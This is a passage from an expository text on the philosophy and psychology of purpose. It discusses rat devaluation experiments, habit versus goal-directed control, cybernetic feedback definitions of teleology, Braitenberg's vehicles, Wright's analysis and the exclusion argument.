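Seligman and Johnston's theory puts the purposive explanation in a form that experiments can test. But the dog's persistence doesn't favour it over every rival. If early training stamped in a tendency to jump at the signal, and nothing has weakened it since, the dog would keep jumping for hundreds of trials even if it expected nothing.

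### Changing what the outcome is worth

Psychologists call a stamped-in tendency of this kind a habit. In a habit, the situation sets off the response because the response paid off there before, and the animal's present view of the outcome plays no part. In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson described what it would take to show that an animal's action is more than this. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) restates their position: an intentional explanation needs experimental evidence that the action rests on an instrumental belief and a desire, combined rationally. An instrumental belief is a belief that the action brings about a certain outcome. So there are two criteria:

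- The belief criterion: the action depends on the animal's knowledge of what the action causes.
- The desire criterion: the action depends on what the outcome is worth to the animal now.

Goal-directed behaviour changes suitably when the route to a result changes or when the result's value changes, and each criterion corresponds to one half of this definition. An experimenter has to check both because, as Bennett (1991) argues in *How to read minds in behavior*, neither belief nor desire can explain behaviour without the other. We can infer what an animal wants from what it does only if we already know what it thinks, and we can infer what it thinks only if we already know what it wants.

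Christopher Adams and Dickinson found a way to change the desire while leaving the belief alone. In experiments they published in 1981, they proceeded as follows:

1. Hungry rats learnt to press a lever for one kind of food pellet. They also received a second kind for nothing, at times unrelated to their pressing.
2. With the lever absent, the experimenters fed the rats pellets and made them ill with lithium chloride after one of the two kinds, so that they came to refuse it. For some rats this was the kind they had earned, and for others it was the free kind.
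3. The lever came back, but pressing it now produced no pellets at all.

Rats that had turned against the earned pellets pressed less than rats that had turned against the free ones.

The lever was absent during the illness, so the rats could not have associated pressing with feeling sick. No pellets came during the test, so a nasty taste could not have punished the presses. Both groups had been ill, so sickness alone can't explain why one pressed less. The groups differed only in whether the bad pellets were the ones that pressing used to bring. The rats that pressed less had learnt first that pressing brought these pellets and later that the pellets were bad, and their behaviour in the test depended on both facts together.

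Butterfill relies on a later experiment by Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, which he simplifies. A rat learns to press a lever for sugar solution, then falls ill, and has no contact with the solution until the lever returns. It then presses as eagerly as a rat that likes sugar. It shows disgust and stops pressing only after it encounters the solution again. Butterfill thinks associations cannot explain this, because the aversion was there from the moment of the illness and should have reduced the pressing at once.

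In the simplified form, though, a habit would produce the same behaviour. The rat would press as before until a press brought something disgusting, and then the habit would weaken. The actual experiments avoided this problem by letting some rats taste the solution again with no lever present. Those rats pressed less when the lever returned, even though pressing produced no solution. It seems that a rat has to taste the food again to discover that it no longer likes it, and can then apply the discovery to the lever. Adams and Dickinson's rats had the chance to discover this because they were given food followed by illness several times.

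A small calculation shows why revaluation separates the two kinds of control. Imagine two artificial rats that can either press or groom, and let grooming always be worth 2. The first stores one number for pressing. After each press that earns a pellet, it moves that number a fifth of the way towards what the pellet turned out to be worth:

new value = old value + 0.2 × (worth of pellet − old value)

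The second stores the fact that pressing brings a pellet, and looks up what a pellet is worth whenever it has to choose.

| Stage | Worth of a pellet | Stored value of pressing | Value worked out from the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After illness, lever absent | −5 | 10 | −5 |
| After 1 bad pellet earned by pressing | −5 | 7 | −5 |
| After 2 | −5 | 4.6 | −5 |
| After 3 | −5 | 2.7 | −5 |
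| After 4 | −5 | 1.1 | −5 |

When the lever returns, the first rat presses it because its stored value for pressing is 10 and its value for grooming is only 2. It takes four bad pellets to bring the value of pressing below that of grooming. The second rat grooms straight away. If no pellets come, as in the real test, the first rat's stored value for pressing will fall towards zero at the same rate whichever kind of pellet made the rat ill. That is why Adams and Dickinson compared groups instead of just counting presses. Researchers in reinforcement learning call the first design model-free and the second model-based.

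### Chicks on the wrong side of the looking-glass

An experimenter can test the belief criterion by changing what an action causes. In 1986 Wayne Hershberger put chicks in an apparatus where the food bowl moved in the same direction as the chick, but twice as fast. The bowl therefore moved further away when the chick ran towards it, and caught up with the chick when it walked away. Hershberger's chicks mostly kept running towards the food, although a chick that knew what its running caused should have learnt to walk away from it.

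Running to food looks purposive, and in an ordinary farmyard it gets the animal fed. Heyes and Dickinson argue that ordinary surroundings therefore can't show whether an animal is acting on a goal. Evolution has fitted many responses to an animal's normal conditions, so a response that involves no belief will look rational there. To distinguish it from one that does, the experimenter has to create conditions in which the usual response no longer leads to the usual result. Loeb did much the same when he put leaves at the dark end of his caterpillars' tube.

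The philosopher Colin Allen and the ethologist Marc Bekoff objected that the chicks might still have been acting on a belief that approaching food would get them food. The chicks got food on about 30% of trials, which could be enough to sustain that belief, just as a person who succeeds that often may reasonably keep trying.

In reply, Heyes and Dickinson present the record of a single pigeon. The bird had learnt that a small visual signal meant food was coming, and it pecked at the signal. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the pigeon pecked, so it could get food only by leaving the signal alone. Over a number of trials the pecking died away. Food then followed the signal again, and the pecking came back. The pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials, and Heyes and Dickinson say that such cycles often continue indefinitely.

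The pecking returned when the bird got food without pecking, which should not have strengthened a belief that pecking brought food. The cycle makes sense if the pigeon pecks at whatever has recently come before food, regardless of what its own pecking does. (Two-factor theory wrongly predicted the same kind of cycle for Solomon's dogs.) As a reply about chicks, this result is indirect because it concerns another species and another response. The published figure also shows only one bird. But the result explains why a success rate of 30% can't be taken as evidence of a belief without knowing which trials succeeded and what the animal did next.

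Allen and Bekoff also objected more generally that no experiment tests a belief attribution by itself, because one can always save the attribution by changing some other assumption. Heyes and Dickinson accept this and give their own example. Suppose a researcher trains hungry rats to press for sugar solution, makes them thirsty instead of hungry, and sees no change in their pressing. Dickinson and Gerard Dawson had found that pressing does change with a shift from hunger to thirst, provided that the rats have previously had the sugar solution and food pellets while thirsty. Without that experience, the shift would not have changed what the rats wanted, so the result would not show that desire has nothing to do with their pressing.

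A failed test may mean that the behaviour is not goal-directed, or that the experimenter altered the wrong thing. Still, Heyes and Dickinson think that too much caution about drawing the first conclusion is the greater danger. People readily see intentions even in sunflowers turning to the light and mimosas closing at a touch, and evidence can support an intentional explanation only if someone specifies what would count against it.

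### Does avoidance itself pass?

Pressing a lever for food is very different from avoiding a shock, and an event that the animal prevents is harder to revalue. Fernando, Urcelay and colleagues (2014), in *Safety signals as instrumental reinforcers during free-operant avoidance*, report a way around this difficulty. Their rats pressed a lever to prevent foot shocks that came without a warning signal. In an earlier experiment with this schedule, the researchers had given rats shocks under morphine, with no lever present. Morphine dulls pain, so the shocks should have come to seem less bad. When then tested without morphine or shocks, these rats pressed less than rats that had received morphine and shocks separately.

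The rats pressed less once shocks mattered less to them, as they would if they were pressing to prevent shocks. This resembles Adams and Dickinson's result, but there is another possible explanation, which the pellet experiment excluded. Fernando and colleagues hold that fear of the chamber motivates this kind of pressing, and they found that rats pressed less when the shocks could come less often. A rat whose recent shocks were dulled by morphine may be less afraid of the chamber, and so press less without knowing that pressing prevents anything. Excluding this explanation would require rats that had learnt two responses to prevent two different harms. If they were acting on a goal, making one harm milder should reduce only the response that prevents it. Fernando and colleagues are suitably cautious, and say that the shock may well control pressing through a representation of some part of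 what pressing does.

The experiments they describe in detail concern the safety signal. Each effective press produced a five-second tone or burst of noise, during which no shock could come. The signal was rewarding. When two levers both prevented shocks but only one produced the signal, seven rats preferred that lever, and they still preferred it when the experimenters turned the shocks off. With only one lever available, removing the signal reduced the rate of avoidance presses but increased pressing during the safe seconds after a press, as we would expect if the signal had been calming the rats.

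The researchers then played the signal to rats under morphine, which should make the signal more pleasant. In a later test without the drug, these rats pressed more for the signal than rats that had received morphine and the signal in separate sessions. Amphetamine did not have this effect. In the last experiment, presses produced no signal for the first ten minutes of the test. If the rats had been pressing to get the signal, those that now found it more pleasant should have pressed more from the start, but they pressed more only when the signal came back.

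In the terms of the table, the rats behaved as though they had a stored value for pressing that only fresh experience of the improved signal could raise. The experiment used only 14 rats, so it could have missed a modest difference in the first ten minutes. But the same rats did show a difference once the signal returned, so the morphine had evidently changed something. On this evidence, a rat pressing a lever to avoid a shock may be acting partly on a goal and partly out of habit. Mowrer and Konorski would then be right that relief strengthens the response, and Seligman and Johnston that the shock still matters as something to prevent.

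Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and prefer some kinds to others. In work published in 2009, Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. Some crabs left, but those in the preferred kind of shell were less likely to. When the experimenters offered a new shell to crabs that had stayed, the ones that had received shocks were more likely to move in and spent less time examining it first. Barry Magee and Elwood later found that crabs were less likely to abandon their shells when the water smelt of a predator.

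These trade-offs are good evidence that leaving the shell isn't a reflex that a given shock always triggers. But they don't meet either of Heyes and Dickinson's criteria. A crab that leaves its shell during a shock is withdrawing from something present. A good shell or the smell of a predator might simply raise the level of shock needed to make it leave, without the crab knowing what leaving would achieve. The crabs' haste in taking a new shell shows that the shock had a lasting effect on them. To test the desire criterion, one would have to teach a crab that some action gets it a shell, change how much it likes that shell while the action is unavailable, and then see whether it still performs the action.

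### How much training makes a habit

Fernando and colleagues suggest that their rats' long training, about a month, may have turned the pressing into a habit. They draw on a well-known finding by Adams, who reported in 1982 that rats trained with 100 rewarded presses pressed less after the food was devalued, but rats trained with 500 did not. Many textbooks concluded that actions begin as goal-directed and become habits with practice.

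Later work has made this conclusion less secure. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla found in the 1980s that rats trained at length on two actions for two different foods remained sensitive to the value of each. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that five attempts to produce habits in people by extended training had all failed. Perhaps a rat with only one lever and one food stops attending to what the lever delivers, while having two actions with different foods keeps a rat attending to what each produces. In any case, the amount of practice is a poor guide to whether an action is a habit. The avoidance of Solomon's dogs may have become a habit after hundreds of jumps, but the number of jumps isn't enough to show that it did.

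A change in an animal's behaviour after revaluation is positive evidence that the outcome's value matters, but a failure to find a change may come from a small sample, a weak change in value, or an oversight like the one with the thirsty rats. Calling a behaviour a habit therefore requires separate proof that the revaluation worked, such as the animal refusing the food when offered it.

### Belief and desire, or a better mechanism

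The second artificial rat in the table passes Adams and Dickinson's test with only one stored link and one stored number, and could be programmed in a few lines. It would be odd to say it wants pellets just because it passes, so one might conclude that real rats have shown no more than a richer mechanism.

But every candidate for a belief in a rat will be a mechanism of some kind, and the test is meant to distinguish two ways such mechanisms can organise behaviour. In one, the animal stores a value for the action itself. In the other, it stores what the action leads to separately from what that result is worth, and combines the two when it acts. A rat's beliefs and desires, if it has any, would have to be organised in the second way. People still disagree about how much more a state needs to count as a belief or desire.

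One requirement from the case of the garden snail was that a belief can be false, and the rats in the extinction test seem to meet it. The lever no longer works, but rats that still like the pellets it used to deliver press it more than rats that don't. So they are acting on outdated information about the lever, not merely on a leftover urge to press. Another requirement was that a belief should combine with different desires to produce different behaviour. The rats that went from hunger to thirst partly meet this, since they had learnt while hungry what the lever did and used that information when thirsty. But they first had to try the food while thirsty, whereas a person would not always need to drink something before working out that it would help.

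A system could also meet the desire criterion, and pass a revaluation test, by storing only the outcome that usually follows each action in the end, without the steps in between. Suppose that a lever opens the door to a room with food. Later, with the lever out of reach, the animal wanders through the rooms and finds that the food has moved to a room that a different lever opens. An animal that knew the steps would switch levers, but this system would keep using the old one, because it had stored only that this lever leads to food. Passing Adams and Dickinson's test therefore doesn't show how much a rat knows about how its action leads to the outcome. Only experiments that change the steps in between can show that.

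Some philosophers would also require that an animal be able to use what it knows for many different purposes, as a person who believes that a shop is shut can use this belief in planning dinner, consoling a friend or writing to the council. The lever experiments don't show that a rat can do this. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, thinks that this is too much to ask. She argues that animals can have "islands of practical rationality", with reasons for acting that hold only in a particular context. For the reasons to be the animal's own, they must be connected with one another and the animal must be able to get them wrong, but it need not be able to apply what it knows to every other subject.

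Rats are probably not aware of their reasons as reasons, but Butterfill points out that people often aren't either. Someone who runs for the last bus and misses it by a long way may not be able to say whether they had hoped to reach the door or to make the driver wait, yet it would be strange to deny that they ran for a purpose. If belief and desire require awareness of reasons, then neither the rat nor the runner has shown any. If they don't, then Adams and Dickinson's experiment could have refuted the claim that the rat presses because it wants the pellet and has learnt that pressing brings it, but didn't. Hershberger's experiment refuted the corresponding claim about chicks.

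## Goal-seeking defined by feedback

Experimenters who devalue a rat's food want to know what the rat has stored about its action and the outcome. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed a definition of purpose that can be applied without knowing what a creature has stored, or whether it has stored anything. Arturo Rosenblueth was a physiologist, Norbert Wiener a mathematician and Julian Bigelow an engineer. Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as behaviour that reduces the gap between a current state and an intended one.

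### Sorting behaviour from the outside

Rosenblueth and colleagues count as behaviour any change in a thing relative to its surroundings. They study it only through the thing's inputs and outputs, and they divide it four times:

1. Active or passive. In active behaviour the thing itself supplies the energy for what it does. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a soaring bird.
2. Purposeful or purposeless. Active behaviour is purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the thing stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event.
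3. With or without feedback. Purposeful behaviour has feedback if signals from the goal correct the movement while it is under way.
4. Predictive or not. A cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse is going to be. An amoeba just follows whatever attracts it, and the authors put tropisms like Loeb's in the same class.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) reserves the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by feedback, which is narrower than the usual meaning. A clock serves its owner's purposes, but its behaviour isn't purposeful because its hands aren't moving towards any final condition. A torpedo that homes in on its target is moving towards one, so the paper calls it intrinsically purposeful.

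This definition of goal-seeking relies on negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls the behaviour, so that a system that overshoots the goal turns back towards it. In positive feedback, part of a system's output returns and adds to its input, as in some amplifiers.

They also write that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back", which is hard to reconcile with their own class of purposeful behaviour without it. Their example of that class is a snake striking at a frog, too fast for anything the snake sees during the strike to change its course. The snake has to see the frog before it strikes, so perhaps they meant only that some signal from the goal is necessary at some time. But negative feedback is control by the remaining error, which a single glance beforehand can't provide. Even this weaker requirement fails for another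 of their examples, a machine that somebody has set to hit a lamp although it is insensitive to light, because the machine never receives a signal from the lamp. The requirement is true of the behaviour they call teleological, and they should have limited it to that.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" argued that teleology was discredited chiefly because people took it to mean that a later event causes an earlier one. Avoidance raises a similar puzzle, because the shock that seems to explain the behavior never comes. In a feedback loop, every cause precedes its effect. A homing torpedo turns because of the sound reaching it at that moment, whether or not it goes on to hit its target.

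### An error of 8

Suppose a hand is 8 centimetres from a glass, and at each step it moves by a fraction *k* of the distance that remains. Then

new error = old error − *k* × old error = (1 − *k*) × old error

A minus sign in the table means that the hand has gone past the glass.

| Step | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1.9 | *k* = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 4 | −7.2 | −8.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
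| 3 | 1 | −5.8 | −10.6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 5.2 | 11.7 |
| 5 | 0.25 | −4.7 | −12.9 |

With *k* = 0.5 the hand settles on the glass without passing it. With *k* = 1.9 it overshoots every time, but each error is nine tenths the size of the last, so the swings die away. With *k* = 2.1 every correction is in the right direction but so big that each error is a tenth larger than the last, and the hand never arrives.

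Delay makes this worse, and both arms and machines act on slightly old information. If each correction uses the error from one step earlier, the swings die away only when *k* is below 1, instead of below 2. Take *k* = 1.1. Without the delay, the errors run 8, −0.8, 0.08, and the hand has practically arrived. With the delay, they run 8, −0.8, −9.6, −8.7, 1.8, 11.4. At the second step the hand is just past the glass, but the correction is still based on the earlier error of 8 centimetres short, so the hand moves further away. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe this problem when they write that badly damped feedback becomes positive at certain frequencies of oscillation.

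Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow thought they had seen this kind of overshooting in patients. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, quotes Wiener's recollection that he and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth whether any illness makes people overshoot when they reach for something and then swing uncontrollably. Rosenblueth answered at once that purpose tremor does this, and that it often follows injury to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. The patient shows no obvious disturbance at rest, but when he carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. The three men suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

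The suggestion explains why the tremor appears only when the patient is trying to do something, since the loop that steers his hand isn't running at rest. But the paper contains no measurements, and the simple loop fits the tremor less closely than it seems to. In the last column of the table the swings grow with time, whereas the patient's grow as the glass nears his mouth. Asking him to hold the glass still halfway would help to show whether his swings depend on time or on distance. If they stayed small there however long he waited, a fixed *k* above 2 could not be the whole explanation.

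### What Taylor objected to

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the definition was far too broad. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) noted that if behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, a motionless object behaves whenever the things around it move. His more damaging examples, as Nahas reports them, are a roulette wheel and a clock. A wheel with a weight added tends to come to rest in one position, and a clock that happens to break down at midnight on the first of January has reached a definite relation in time to another event. By the definition, the weight and the breakdown would have given these machines a purpose.

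He also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A torpedo that sinks a ship also blows itself up, and both are final conditions of its run. We take the sinking to be the goal because we know why navies buy torpedoes, not because the torpedo's inputs and outputs single it out. The definition is open to this objection because it counts behaviour as purposeful when one "may" interpret it that way. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" itself calls the definition vague but keeps the concept of purpose as useful.

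Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same year. Nahas notes that they revised their classification to allow passive purposeful behaviour, accepting the weighted roulette wheel as an example along with the compass needle. They also insisted that we must be able to recognise a purpose from the act, without studying or speculating about what is inside the thing that acts. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes their illustration of a car that follows a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if the car had mechanical sense organs and controls instead of a human driver.

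The example is a good reply to anyone who thinks that purposeful behaviour must look different when a mind produces it, since the man on the road is in the same danger either way. But it doesn't show how to identify the goal, because the description of the case already includes the "clear purpose". A driver who meant only to frighten the man and brake at the last moment would drive the same way until then.

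In a rejoinder, Taylor supplied the definition his critics had found missing from his first paper. He proposed that behaviour is purposeful when the agent desires something still in the future, believes the behaviour will help bring it about, and acts accordingly. The belief can be tacit. When a chair collapses under a man, we may say he had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. Taylor was in effect claiming that every purposive explanation is an intentional one. His definition excludes the roulette wheel and the clock, but it also excludes the homing torpedo, unless torpedoes have beliefs, and it doesn't settle which animals have them.

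William Powers, who wanted to rebuild psychology on control theory, offered a better way to identify the goal. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978), he argued that a control system controls its input rather than its output. It compares what it senses with a reference value and acts to cancel any difference. An observer can therefore identify the goal by disturbing various quantities and seeing which ones the system restores. If someone holds a candle under a thermostat, the heating goes off and the room gets cold, so the thermostat is controlling the temperature of its own sensor. It controls the room's temperature only insofar as the two agree. Any observer who tries this will get the same answer, whatever they think thermostats are for.

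The method can also show that an observer has assumed the wrong goal. Powers describes a pilot who deliberately holds the artificial horizon above its mark to lose altitude. An experimenter who assumes that the pilot wants it centred will record an error where the pilot sees none. So Taylor was right that watching a system's behaviour may not reveal its goal, but he was too pessimistic about what an experimenter could find out by interfering with it. Disturbing the system won't settle whether the quantity it controls should be called a purpose.

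### Looking for something that isn't there

The 1943 definition requires a goal that exists and can send signals. The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised this as a difficulty in 1959, though the Harvard philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had already encountered it in 1918. Perry's example, which Nahas quotes, is someone hunting for a pin that isn't there. The hunt is obviously purposeful, but there is no pin to reflect light to the searcher or to be any distance from their hand, so the feedback loop has no error to reduce.

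Perry had avoided the problem in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917) by defining an action as purposive when its agreement with the agent's expectation determines it. This definition covers a search for a pin in a room without pins, because the searcher can still expect to find one. Perry later wrote instead of a "propensity" in the animal that drives the search, but Nahas complains, with some justice, that it was never quite clear what a propensity was.

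In Powers's theory, the reference value does this job. Engineers usually let the user set a machine's reference, as with the dial on a thermostat. But Powers argues that a living thing's reference is set by processes inside it, and that "purpose" is just another name for this reference. The person hunting for the pin compares what they see with how a pin would look, and the mismatch can keep the search going even though the pin doesn't exist.

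This repair means giving up the rule that one may look only at inputs and outputs, since the reference value is inside the system. Scheffler and Taylor might not have objected. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, observes that they and other critics mainly criticized the "black box" approach and the word "teleological", and largely accepted the concept of feedback itself.

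A more serious limitation is that the mismatch can't guide the search the way an error of 8 guides the hand. Every bare patch of carpet is equally unlike a pin, so the comparison doesn't show where to look next. The searcher must either use other information, such as a memory of where the sewing box fell, or keep moving until the mismatch ends, much as Jennings's Paramecium keeps changing course until it gets past an obstacle.

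### A vehicle that flees from a lamp

If purpose depends on what is inside an animal or machine, it matters how well people can guess what that is. In 1915 Edwin Holt, whose Harvard courses Wiener attended, imagined a swimming creature with an eyespot connected to a fin on the opposite side. This creature swims in circles, but adding a second eyespot and fin makes it swim towards the light. Holt held that only then does its behaviour refer to an object outside it.

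In *Vehicles* (1984) the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg designed a whole family of such creatures on paper. One of them flees from light. It has two wheels at the back, each with its own motor, and two light sensors at the front. One wire runs from the left sensor to the left motor, and another from the right sensor to the right motor. The more light a sensor receives, the faster its motor turns. When there is a lamp ahead and to the left, the following happens:

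1. The left sensor is nearer the lamp and receives more light, say 6 units against 4.
2. The left wire drives the left motor at 6, and the right wire drives the right motor at 4.
3. The left wheel covers more ground than the right, so the vehicle swings to the right, away from the lamp.
4. Once the lamp is behind it, both sensors receive weak and nearly equal light. The vehicle goes straight on, slowing down as it gets darker.

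Braitenberg says that an observer would call this vehicle a coward. If the wires cross, so that each sensor drives the motor on the other side, the vehicle turns towards the lamp and speeds up as it approaches. An observer would then call it aggressive.

If the lamp is exactly in front of the first vehicle, both sensors receive the same light, both wheels turn at the same speed, and the vehicle accelerates into the lamp. If the lamp is slightly to one side, turning increases the difference in light between the sensors, so the vehicle turns further. The feedback is positive when the vehicle faces the lamp and becomes negative when it faces away. Nothing in the vehicle represents darkness or safety, and it has no reference value to compare with the light. Yet it would count as teleological under the 1943 scheme, because it moves under its own power, one may interpret its behaviour as directed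 to a place away from the lamp, and light from the lamp continuously corrects its course.

Braitenberg concluded from such examples that it is easier to invent a machine that behaves in a certain way than to work out from its behaviour how a machine works. He also thought that people who see only the behaviour will usually guess a mechanism more complicated than the real one. One reason is that the surroundings partly determine the behaviour. The vehicle turns and slows because of how the light falls, but an observer may attribute the whole path to the vehicle itself.

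Braitenberg supports this claim about observers with thought experiments, not with a study of what observers guess. His readers also see the wiring before they meet the "coward" vehicle, so they can hardly say what they would have guessed without it. The claim is most plausible for people who watch without interfering. Anyone free to move the lamp would sooner or later see the vehicle drive into it and start to doubt that it was afraid. People can also underestimate what a mechanism can do, as Pflüger did with his frogs.

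Where the claim is right, it counts against Taylor's definition more than against the one he attacked. Rosenblueth and colleagues infer nothing about the inside of the vehicle, so they can't overestimate it. Someone who applies Taylor's definition has to decide whether the vehicle has a desire and a belief, and this is the judgement Braitenberg expects observers to get wrong. *Folk-Psychological Explanations* gives the example of a chameleon that flicks out its tongue at a fly. It is plausible that the chameleon wants the fly and thinks this is how to get it. But if someone discovers a single mechanism by which the fly's position fixes the tongue's movement, thoughtful people will take this as evidence that the chameleon had no such thought. Most of them would say the same about the vehicle if they found its two wires.

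### Behaviour that occurs because of what it tends to do

One may agree about the chameleon's beliefs and still think that it flicks out its tongue in order to catch flies. Larry Wright, an American philosopher, gave an analysis in 1972 that allows this. On his view, an animal's behaviour is for a certain result if two things are true:

- The behaviour tends to bring about the result.
- The behaviour occurs because it tends to bring about the result.

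Unlike the feedback definition, this analysis requires no signal from the goal. It also doesn't make the future cause the past, at least on the usual reading, because the explanation cites the behaviour's tendency, not its result. A rat may press a lever because presses have brought pellets, and a snail may withdraw its horn because doing so protected its ancestors' noses. The analysis covers both cases, and therefore both goal-directed behaviour and purpose in the historical sense. One still has to specify which process makes the "because" true. Hershberger's chicks, for example, may have run towards their food because running had fed earlier chicks, not because it had recently fed these ones.

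In *Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior*, Nissen denies that intentional human action has the structure Wright describes, and he thinks that reverse causation remains a problem for the analysis when it is applied to other animals. The point about human action looks right. A woman who walks to a permanently closed shop goes because she believes she can buy milk there, and she would go whether or not the trip tended to get her any. The charge of reverse causation is less convincing if the tendency belongs to a kind of behaviour that has occurred before, since the causes in the rat's history all come before the press they explain.

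### A thermostat, a marble and a fox

A thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 17 registers an error of 3 degrees and turns on the heating. This is negative feedback, so the thermostat is purposeful by the 1943 definition. It also satisfies Wright's analysis, because its switching tends to keep the room warm and people chose the device for that reason. But the result explains the switching only through those people's choice. If an electrician wired the thermostat backwards, it would go on heating a hot room until somebody noticed. According to Nahas, the philosopher Hans Jonas complained that cybernetics confuses serving a purpose with carrying one out. Wright's analysis explains where the thermostat's purpose comes from, but it too counts both serving a purpose and carrying one out as acting for a result.

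A marble pushed up the side of a bowl rolls back, overshoots, and after several smaller swings comes to rest at the bottom. A graph of its distance from the bottom would look much like the column for *k* = 1.9. In 1943 Rosenblueth and colleagues could exclude the marble as passive, because the hand that pushed it supplied the energy. They could no longer exclude it for that reason once Rosenblueth and Wiener had admitted compass needles and weighted roulette wheels.

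They might still say that the marble gets no signal about its distance from the bottom, because the slope just pushes it. From outside, though, a slope and a signal can have the same effects. A marble in a steady draught comes to rest a little way up the side. Similarly, a feedback loop with *k* = 0.5 that receives a steady push of 1 at every step settles at an error of 2, where each correction cancels the push. Feedback can therefore exclude the marble only if we look at the parts inside each system. A thermostat has a sensor, and a dial that changes the goal without changing the rest of the device, whereas giving the marble a new resting place requires tilting or reshaping the bowl.

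Wright's analysis excludes the marble more directly. Rolling tends to bring the marble to the bottom, but the marble rolls because of gravity and the slope, not because rolling has that result. If the slope led to the edge of a table, the marble would roll off. The analysis also deals with Taylor's machines. If a cheat weighted the roulette wheel to favour one number, the wheel stops there because stopping there makes the cheat money. The clock that broke down at the new year did so for no such reason. These are the right answers, but they depend on knowing the machine's history. A wheel that favoured the same number because of a flaw in the wood would turn and stop in the same way, but for no purpose.

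A fox digs at a burrow that a rabbit left yesterday. The fox receives no signal from the rabbit, and the scent at the entrance can lead it only to the burrow. Rosenblueth and colleagues could class the digging as purposeful without feedback, like a snake's strike, except that the snake strikes after seeing a frog that is really there. If the fox has an internal reference value, as Powers proposes, it can keep digging until it senses a rabbit or something else interrupts it.

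On Wright's analysis, the digging counts as goal-directed if we judge it by its kind. Digging at burrows does tend to produce rabbits, and foxes probably dig because it does. But this digging belongs to several kinds, including digging at burrows that smell of rabbit, which often succeeds, and digging at empty burrows, which never does. The sensible choice is the kind that the fox can tell apart from others, and this fox can't tell that the burrow is empty. So the analysis needs an account of what the fox can detect, as well as a tendency and a history.

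An alchemist who heats lead to make gold is a harder case for Wright, because heating lead doesn't tend to produce gold under any description and never has. Nissen raises impossible goals as an objection. *Operant Conditioning and a Paradox of Teleology*, which defends Wright against a different critic, allows that some of the counterexamples suggest a close connection between goal-directedness and belief and desire. Taylor's rejoinder seems correct for the alchemist, who heats the lead because he wants gold and believes that heating it will make some. We don't need to attribute a similar desire and belief to the fox to explain why it digs, because digging at burrows does catch rabbits.

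## Whether a complete mechanical explanation rules out purpose

Suppose a physiologist could trace every nerve impulse from the alchemist's brain to his hand on the bellows, and show that after those impulses the hand was bound to move. It is tempting to conclude that his desire for gold had nothing to do with it. Philosophers call the reasoning behind this conclusion the exclusion argument:

1. Completeness: every bodily movement that no outside force produces has a sufficient mechanistic cause.
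2. Exclusion: an event with one sufficient explanation needs no second, independent one.
3. Independence: an explanation by purpose is independent of the mechanistic explanation.
4. Therefore, purpose explains no bodily movement.

People who use the argument often leave the independence premise unstated. The argument fails without it, because an explanation that depends on the mechanistic one, or restates it, is not a second, independent explanation.

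### The man on the ladder

In *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, Malcolm (1968) imagines a complete neurophysiology that explains and predicts every human movement not caused by an outside push or pull. Under its laws, an organism with a certain structure would make a certain movement whenever it was in a certain neural state. The laws would include nothing about what anyone wanted. There is still no such theory.

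In Malcolm's example, a man climbs a ladder to get back a hat that has blown onto a roof. The ordinary explanation also relies on a general principle, that someone who wants his hat back and believes he must climb a ladder to get it will climb unless something interferes. Malcolm argues that experience could never refute this principle. If the man had a ladder, didn't fear heights or suspect that somebody would take the ladder away, and had nothing else to stop him, but still stayed on the ground, we would conclude that he wasn't really trying to get his hat back. A neural law is different, because no description of a neural state implies, by its meaning alone, that a hand will move.

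Malcolm infers that neural laws can't be more basic than principles about purposes. He contrasts these principles with a law about hunger. Going without food makes people hungry, but only by starving their cells, so a law about starved cells can be used to predict when the law about missed meals will fail. The principle about the hat can't fail, so there are no failures for a neural law to predict, and neuroscience could not refute the principle. At most it could show that the principle never applies to anyone.

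Malcolm thinks a complete neurophysiology would show this. If the man's neural state was sufficient for his climb, he would have gone up the ladder in the same way without wanting his hat. The same would hold for every human movement. We call something a cause only if, at least sometimes, the effect would not have happened without it, so no desire or intention would ever cause a movement. Malcolm also thinks it makes no sense to speak of intentions that never affect behaviour, so nobody would have intentions.

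### Charles Taylor's open question

Malcolm took the point about meaning from the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor (not the Richard Taylor who criticised the feedback definition of purpose). In *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), Charles Taylor treated the completeness of mechanical explanation as a question for research. The basic laws of behaviour might themselves be purposive. Under such a law, an animal does something because its situation and make-up are such that doing it will bring about a certain result. If no mechanistic law explained the purposive one, the completeness premise would be false.

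Taylor thought that argument alone could not settle whether there are basic purposive laws. In his view, a successful mechanistic theory would show that there are none, but failure to find one would not prove that there are, since somebody might find one later. So far the evidence favours a complete mechanical explanation, at least for simple withdrawal. Researchers who trace how a snail withdraws its horn or a sea slug its gill keep finding cells and chemicals, and have not yet reached a step that they can explain only by its result. Extending this to a man fetching his hat is a reasonable extrapolation.

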